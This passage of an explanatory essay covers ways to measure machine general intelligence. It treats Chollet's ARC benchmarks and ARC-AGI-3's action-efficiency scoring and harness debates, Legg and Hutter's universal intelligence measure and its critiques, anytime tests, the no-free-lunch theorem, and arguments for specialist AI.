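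He advises testers to control for what they cannot calculate by comparing systems on the same tasks, setting the same standard of skill, and choosing tasks that call for similar prior knowledge. They can then compare how much experience each system needs to reach that standard. Using the same tasks is important because a system that learned board games quickly but could learn nothing else would do very well if it were tested only on board games.

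### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer has to be right, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

The puzzles control for priors by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of assumptions people seem to be born with about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the behaviour of agents with goals. They control for experience by giving everyone the same few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

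Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. The Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for one of the originals.

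The winning competition entry solved 24% of the new puzzles in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen built the 2026 winner with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project. The system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

By then the Foundation suspected that general models had learned the puzzle format, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention the benchmark or any colours. The model's reasoning still used the correct colour for each number, which suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. A developer could go further and have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the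 results. The model would then be very familiar with this type of puzzle, even though it had never seen the private ones.

Grid puzzles are also limited as tests of learning because they provide all the examples at once. The result therefore does not measure how much information a test-taker would have needed to collect independently.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

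Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the finished games, 25 are public demonstrations, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the competition. The designers made the last two groups, which are private, harder than the public games and deliberately unlike them.

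The Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game once, without instructions, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. When the Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, though many attempts failed.

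### The action-efficiency score

An action is a move that affects the game, such as pressing a key. The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes on a level with a human baseline, which is the median number among the people who finished that level (the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people). If h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions, the level score is:

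S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio makes the penalty for inefficiency steeper, since the system that takes 20 actions would otherwise score 50%. The Foundation gives the example of a system that takes 100 actions and scores 1%. In official tests this system would score 0%, because testers save money by stopping a system once it has used five times the human median.

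The 1.15 cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the results. The Foundation says the highest possible level score is 115%, but the printed formula squares the capped ratio, which gives 132%. The difference is small in practice because no game score can exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it takes. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on those three levels, it gets 10%. A system that finishes all five levels but takes slightly more than three times as many actions as people do also gets 10%, so a low score alone does not show whether a system failed to understand the game or understood it slowly.

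Actions are a reasonable stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula, and anyone can count them, which isn't true of his measure. But the count includes both the moves a player makes to learn the game and the moves needed to finish it. Suppose a level takes 30 actions for someone who already knows the solution, and on a first attempt a person finishes it in 45 and an AI system in 35. The system may have learned the rules from fewer experiments, or it may have experimented just as much and then planned a shorter route. The Foundation also records the best possible playthrough for each level, so testers could subtract the number of actions in it from a player's total to separate the moves needed to finish from the rest.

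A system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering this score, because reasoning does not count as an action. Chollet's paper mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as other things a learner might use efficiently. ARC-AGI-3's main score measures none of them directly, although the leaderboard shows cost alongside the score.

### From under 1% to a perfect score

At launch, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. The scores below are for the private games used to test commercial models. The standard harness is the ARC Prize Foundation's minimal software, and the provider's harness uses memory features from the model's developer.

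| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The early models often identified what a key did without working out how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 recorded attempts. GPT-5.5 misidentified one game as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted actions testing that idea. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while incorrectly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight.

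GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the organisers attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so its skill at inferring rules from a few fixed examples had not yet fully carried over to games where a system must find its own evidence.

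GPT-6 Astra closed most of the remaining gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept unusually compact notes in its own shorthand, recording objects, rules and planned moves. With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

The organisers found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually finished about as efficiently as a person, though they had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Most of the progress since March therefore seems to have come from models understanding more of the games. The score still can't show exactly how much of Astra's advantage over people came from learning faster and how much from planning better routes.

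Astra was efficient only in its use of actions. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its human testers a participation fee of roughly $13 per game attempted. The comparison is rough because the fee was mostly for people's time, but measuring learning by cost would have ranked people well ahead.

The ARC Prize Foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using the provider's harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, in which teams build systems for the benchmark, with a score of 72.56%.

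### How much the harness contributes

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness before it released Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, 2026) explains that the company's models reason privately before each reply, and that its products keep this reasoning for later steps. The standard harness discarded the reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief accompanying notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again before each move.

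The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. On a long level, the model would lose its early discoveries.

Bigio and Sanders changed two settings, one to keep the model's private reasoning and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale. The model itself had not changed, so the original settings had clearly lowered its score. OpenAI's comparison with Opus 5 was weaker, because Opus 5's 30.2% was an official score and the public games are easier than the private ones.

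The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that comparisons between providers could be less equal if they use different settings.

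The ARC Prize Foundation had good reason to worry about specially built harnesses. A Duke University team developed one while studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Since the model was the same, the improvement depended on how well the researchers' strategy happened to suit the game. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had supplied some of the priors. A setting that only preserves a model's earlier reasoning contains no advice about the games, so it is much harder to dismiss as outside help.

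ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness compares all models through the same minimal interface, and the organisers believe a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider's harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory was its main difficulty:

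| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its earlier reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Without it, the model scored lower despite using far more effort. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it chooses to write, so it also tests whether the model can judge what is worth remembering. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that the games are largely solvable with notes alone, but judging what to remember, though useful, is a different skill from learning the rules of a game.

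The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier and did not have to rely on written notes. For comparing models with each other, an advantage of the standard harness is that it still separates the leaders, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score close to the maximum with their providers' harnesses. But the standard harness does not affect every model equally. Switching to the provider's harness adds about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and about 48 to Argon's.

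Both scores reflect the model and its tools, and adding more tools makes the comparison with people less direct. In another experiment, the organisers let Astra write and run code, and it built maze solvers and simulators for individual games. The organisers attribute those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no similar tools.

### Practice on similar games

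A model may have practised on thousands of similar games before it first sees an ARC-AGI-3 game. The action-efficiency score doesn't account for that practice, but Chollet's formula would count it as part of the model's priors (P), which include everything relevant that a system contains when it starts a task.

This difference can reverse a ranking. In the card-game example, the fast learner started with 200 of the 1,000 bits, received 400 through experience and scored 0.67. Suppose another system has practised similar card games, so it starts with 600 bits, receives 200 through experience and works out the last 200 itself. It needs half as much experience with the new game, so it would probably do better on a score that counts actions. Under Chollet's formula, however, it scores 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25, because it began with most of the solution.

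Opus 5 may be a real example of a model that scored higher on a benchmark because it had trained on similar tasks. Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it improved much more on that benchmark than on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also weak evidence because it rests on a single unfamiliar game.

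The ARC Prize Foundation calls training on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to limit its official leaderboard to systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark. The private games differ from the public ones, which reduces the benefit of such training. But it is impossible to tell from a count of actions what a model practised beforehand, and the more varied the practice was, the harder it is to distinguish from general training.

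Human testers also had decades of experience with objects, obstacles and goals, and many had presumably played video games for years. The core-knowledge rule is supposed to make most of that experience irrelevant. But people have also learned that pressing every button once is a sensible way to start an unfamiliar game, and it would be odd to forbid a model from learning the same thing. A fair test would allow general habits of exploration and exclude knowledge of particular game mechanics, but nobody has found a precise boundary between them.

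### What a perfect score leaves open

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails at games people learn in a few minutes does not meet this definition, but learning such games is not enough to meet it, because the definition covers every human skill. The organisers said that success on the games would not be enough when they launched ARC-AGI-3, well before any model came close to saturating it, so they did not change the standard after Astra succeeded.

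They also list limits of the benchmark. Its games have a fixed format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Much human learning lacks these features. Someone starting a new job may get contradictory feedback, deal with people whose behaviour changes, and spend months finding out what counts as doing well.

ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning over a short period. A player has to carry lessons from one level to the next but need not remember anything after the game ends. Chollet's formula similarly treats a system as if it started each new task with only its original knowledge, though he notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning. A model could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still fail the tests of long-term memory storage on which GPT-5 scored zero.

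The Foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and it replaces its tests as models master them. The series is therefore better at showing that a gap exists than at showing that none is left. A perfect score might mean that models now learn as efficiently as people in general, or that the designers have not yet thought of the right test. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Some untrained people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but it is not obvious that they will do as well on these new tasks.

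## Universal intelligence: one score over all computable environments

Chollet's formula leaves the tester to choose the set of tasks. Legg and Hutter had avoided that choice in 2007 by including every environment that a computer program could simulate. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that definition into a formula that gives each agent a single score between 0 and 1, called its universal intelligence.

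### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula treats every test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It must learn what earns reward by trial and error, so the tester does not need to explain the task in words.

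In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds and switch. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, test or problem fits this framework.

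An agent's performance in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Comparing totals requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent immediately earns 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter build this weighting into the rewards each environment gives, and require only that the total never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

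### Weighting environments by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a tester cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people already rely on this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and gives 58 as the fifth.

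Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which Chollet later wrote as H. The K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a typical random string of the same length has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. An environment's K is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

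Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers all computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit. V measures the agent's performance in each environment. Summing over environments makes the score also reflect flexibility, because an agent that earns reward in only one environment adds only one term to its score.

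An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with an intricate hidden structure could still give the full reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but easy. The difficulty-based measures described earlier would put it at the easy end of the scale. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted to favour agents that try simple explanations first.

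### A specialist against a mediocre generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. In A the agent has to keep pressing one button, in B it has to alternate between two buttons, and in C it has to play a complicated board game. A specialist plays the board game perfectly but scores 0 in A and B, while a generalist scores 0.3 in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
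|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press one button | 2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B: alternate between two buttons | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C: board game | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.001** | **0.113** |

The generalist's score is more than 100 times the specialist's. Even an agent that earned 0.003 in each environment would beat the specialist. The rules of a real board game would take far more than 10 bits to write down, so the actual gap would be much wider.

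### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter rank several agents by reasoning about the formula, without running tests. They rank an agent that acts at random lowest among agents that are not trying to fail, because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. Its V for chess is high, but chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the other environments. They add that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers adapted it.

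A very basic learning program ranks above Deep Blue because it can use some of the structure in a great many environments. The program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

Adding memory and foresight improves this program. Memory helps in an environment where the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from the one before. The basic program can't learn this because its table does not include its own past actions, but a version that remembers the last two cycles can. Foresight helps in an environment where the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn 16 times as much on the way down. A program that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb.

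This ranking is plausible but not proved for every case. A program with a longer memory has a bigger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly, and a slow learner can miss much of the reward when the total is limited. In the alternating environment, each reward is half the size of the one before, so about 97% of the available reward is gone after five chances.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each cycle, it adjusts these probabilities to fit what it has seen, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because finding K for every environment is impossible. AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI and both use the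 same weights.

They did not know where people would rank. They suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

### A definition that nobody can compute

The formula requires K for infinitely many environments, and K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though nobody can check for every possible regularity. If mathematicians instead defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore think it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

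They also leave out the computing power an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They would even accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Chollet would object that the table's intelligence belongs to whoever filled it in. This disagreement is about what "intelligence" should mean, and someone who only wants to know what a machine can do has little reason to prefer Chollet's answer. Unlike computing power, learning speed does affect the score, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward.

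### How much the simplest environments count

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) calculate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less have about 95% of the total weight. A genius who was careless with trivial problems would therefore score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection with a cut-off of 100 bits. Almost all environments are more complex than that, but the rest determine nearly the whole score.

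A high score implies some breadth, since an agent can't get one without doing well in most of the simple environments, but it implies little about how well the agent does in complex ones. In the three-environment example, the highest possible score is 0.376, and an agent could reach 0.375 without ever winning the board game.

Lower scores don't show whether an agent is broad. An agent that is perfect in A and useless in B and C scores 0.250, while one that earns 0.66 in all three scores 0.248. The first agent can only press one button, yet it ranks slightly higher. Deep Blue therefore scores low because it specialises in something complex, and a specialist in something simple would score much higher. Goertzel's entropy measure would distinguish the one-button agent from the agent that earns 0.66 in all three environments.

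### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and in effect fixes the language. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that programmers can describe compactly with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments built on logical rules.

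Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines' languages. This difference hardly matters for a very long string. But K is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a difference of 8 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 256. Suppose the board game takes 2 bits on another machine and the button-pressing environment takes 10. Without any change to either agent, the specialist now scores 0.250 and the generalist still scores 0.113.

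Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be if the choice is unrestricted.

One of their proofs uses an environment in which an agent that starts with the action AIXI would take never receives any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action always receives the maximum. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI, built for the original machine, then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

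Leike and Hutter also show that a bad reference machine can make AIXI itself perform badly. They construct one that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it ever departs from a fixed rule. AIXI then follows the rule as long as doing so offers more than a negligible expected reward, so it never learns that departing from the rule is safe. If the task is to predict a sequence of ones and zeros and the rule gets every third prediction right, an AIXI that plans ahead will earn a third of the reward, while random guessing would earn half on average. By the original measure, an AIXI built this way can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable choice of reference machine.

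These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. A defender of the measure could exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily others can simulate them, which failed because the averages he needed do not exist. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine would limit the bias, but somebody would have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which is a fair description of the formula when no machine is specified. Simple, ordinary machines might still rank agents similarly, and testers can check this by trying several.

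### Testing agents on random programs

Legg and Veness built a computable approximation called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generate programs at random, use each one as an environment, and average the agent's rewards. They don't need to calculate K, because generating programs one random bit at a time produces short programs more often than long ones, which applies the weights automatically.

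Legg and Veness use a version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as their reference machine. Some random programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance, so they discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero. Using BF makes the choice of reference machine explicit, but does not solve the problem of which one to use. They note that a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would suit the real world better but would be much harder to build.

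### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that an examiner could give to a person, an animal or a program and stop at any moment, with a score that improves the longer the test runs. To exclude environments that reveal little about an agent, they required that its actions always be able to affect its later rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random must average zero. They also replaced K with a computable measure that combines the length of the environment's program with the time it takes to respond.

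The test adapts to the agent. It begins with an environment of complexity 1 and a time limit of one microsecond, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an unused environment at about the current level of complexity.
2. Let the agent interact with it until time runs out, and record the average reward.
3. Change the complexity level in proportion to that reward. At level 4, an average of 0.5 raises the level to 5 and an average of −0.5 lowers it to 3.
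4. Increase the time limit by half.

The final score is the average reward over all the environments used. Because the level falls in proportion to the loss, an agent gains little by doing badly on purpose to return to easy environments.

Starting the time limit at a microsecond makes the test suitable for very fast programs, but it greatly lowers the scores of slower agents. The limit takes 35 increases to pass one second. In a 20-minute test with about 50 environments, a person who needs a second to act would get zero in the first 35 and could not average more than about 0.3, even with perfect scores in the rest. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to count in this version, though it matters less as the test gets longer. They also offer a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time.

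Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted the test to produce a single score but acknowledged that an agent's results are hard to reduce to one number. Two agents' curves of average reward against environment complexity may cross, and their ranking then depends on which levels of complexity get the most weight. In their illustration, the agent that comes last in very complex environments comes second when simple environments get most of the weight. They treat such a curve as a supplement that helps explain the score.

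### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of this test, without the adaptive steps, to 20 people (doctoral students and staff from a university department) and a program. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation and corrects the table after every step.

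Each participant moved between cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in fixed, repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The characters appeared as neutral symbols, so participants had to work out which was which and then predict where Good would go. The seven exercises had 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 steps each, with 350 steps in total. Q-learning did the same exercises through an interface suited to a program.

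| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward (random play averages 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The study included too few people to show that they and the program performed equally well, but a large human advantage is unlikely, because the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of the program. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, so the complexity measure at least partly reflected how hard the exercises were.

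Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they conclude that the test was probably not general enough. The program had an advantage because they had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. But people could carry lessons from one exercise to the next. The researchers mainly blame the choice of environments. When simple programs generate the exercises, most of the patterns are short and repetitive, and they offer little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with other agents that react.

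A defender of universal intelligence could instead accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had suggested that people might not do especially well. Anyone who rejects the score because people are obviously more intelligent than Q-learning is judging the test by a human standard, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary. But seven small exercises are a very limited sample of all computable environments, so the result is much stronger evidence against this test than against the definition.

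The researchers next sought more realistic test environments. Their anYnt project page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists a follow-up paper that proposes drawing them from a "Darwin-Wallace distribution". A more realistic selection might well distinguish people from Q-learning, but someone would have to decide what counts as realistic, and Legg and Hutter had included every computable environment to avoid that kind of choice.

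## Which tasks a measure of generality should include

The choice of tasks can change which of two agents looks more general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on those three routes, but Beth will do better on any other trip.

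A tester can't avoid choosing which tasks to include by using every possible task and counting them all equally, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every agent would then get the same average score under certain conditions.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready study programs that search a finite set of options for a good one, such as the cheapest delivery route. A problem assigns each option one of a finite number of values, and the program can learn an option's value only by trying it. The program never tries the same option twice, and it may use all its earlier results to choose the next one. Its score can depend in any way on the values it finds, but not on how long it spends choosing.

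The theorem compares any two such programs, a and b. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write it as:

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Both sums cover every possible problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that program a finds in its first m tries, c is the rule that turns the list into a score, and δ is 1 when that score equals k and 0 otherwise. Each sum therefore counts the problems on which its program scores exactly k. The two counts are always equal, so both programs have the same average score over all problems, even if one of them picks options at random.

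An example with four closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are 16 possible arrangements, and a player wants to find a prize in as few openings as possible. Whichever box the player opens first holds a prize in 8 of the 16 arrangements. If it is empty, 8 arrangements remain, and the second box holds a prize in 4 of them. The third holds one in 2 of the remaining 4, and the fourth in 1 of the last 2. In the final arrangement, all the boxes are empty. Every strategy gets these same results, because the contents of the open boxes give no clue to the contents of the closed ones.

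The theorem assumes that all the problems are equally likely. Suppose the player learns that there is exactly one prize, equally likely to be in any box. Every strategy then needs 2.5 openings on average, so they still tie. But if the prize is never in the fourth box, opening the boxes from left to right takes 2 openings on average, while starting with the fourth box and then going from left to right takes 3.

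Igel and Toussaint show that programs tie on a set of equally likely problems if, and only if, shuffling the values among the options of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Few sets meet this condition. Of the 65,535 ways to select one or more of the 16 arrangements, only 31 qualify by their formula. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to qualify either, because similar options tend to have similar values. For example, swapping two stops on a delivery route rarely turns the cheapest route into the most expensive one.

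Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem for programs that learn from examples. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner correctly classifies half of the examples it has not seen when its results are averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes.

### The case for specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem in a broader argument against making generality the goal of AI research. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun is a co-author.

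They first argue that people are not general. Evolution made people good at tasks that mattered for survival, and people overlook the tasks they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people cannot do well.

Goldfeder and colleagues set three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be consistent (only something general can meet it), and researchers must be able to assess progress. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one criterion.

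| Definition | Criterion it fails | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Feasible | Finite resources cannot give strong performance in all computable environments |
| Morris and colleagues | Feasible | Finite resources cannot give both breadth and high performance without adaptation |
| Chollet | Consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Consistent | Human cognition is not general |
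| OpenAI's charter | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement goal. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. Testers would measure how quickly it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's learning efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, and conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

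The no-free-lunch theorem gives little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' feasibility objection. It applies when all problems count equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and Morris and colleagues consider only tasks that people do. The theorem also implies that no learning method adapts faster than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so SAI would be as impossible as AGI if it had to cover all of them. SAI avoids this objection only because it is limited to human tasks and useful ones, and the definitions in the table avoid it through a similar limit. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings of "utility" but don't define it. Until someone does, a tester can't select the tasks on which to measure learning speed.

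Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a finite amount of energy has almost none left for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. But this matters less if learning one task helps with another. They accept that training on tasks with a shared structure can help, and point out that conflicting tasks can make each other worse. How much a generalist loses will therefore depend on the tasks, and has to be measured. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Its users would still be using a single general agent.

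The consistency objection is mostly about the word "general". A general practitioner is general compared with a heart surgeon, even though neither can treat every disease. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and researchers who regard people as the model of generality may aim only to imitate them. This is a good reason to include some tasks that people can't do, since a measure based only on human abilities would leave out skills such as echolocation.

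### General without being universal

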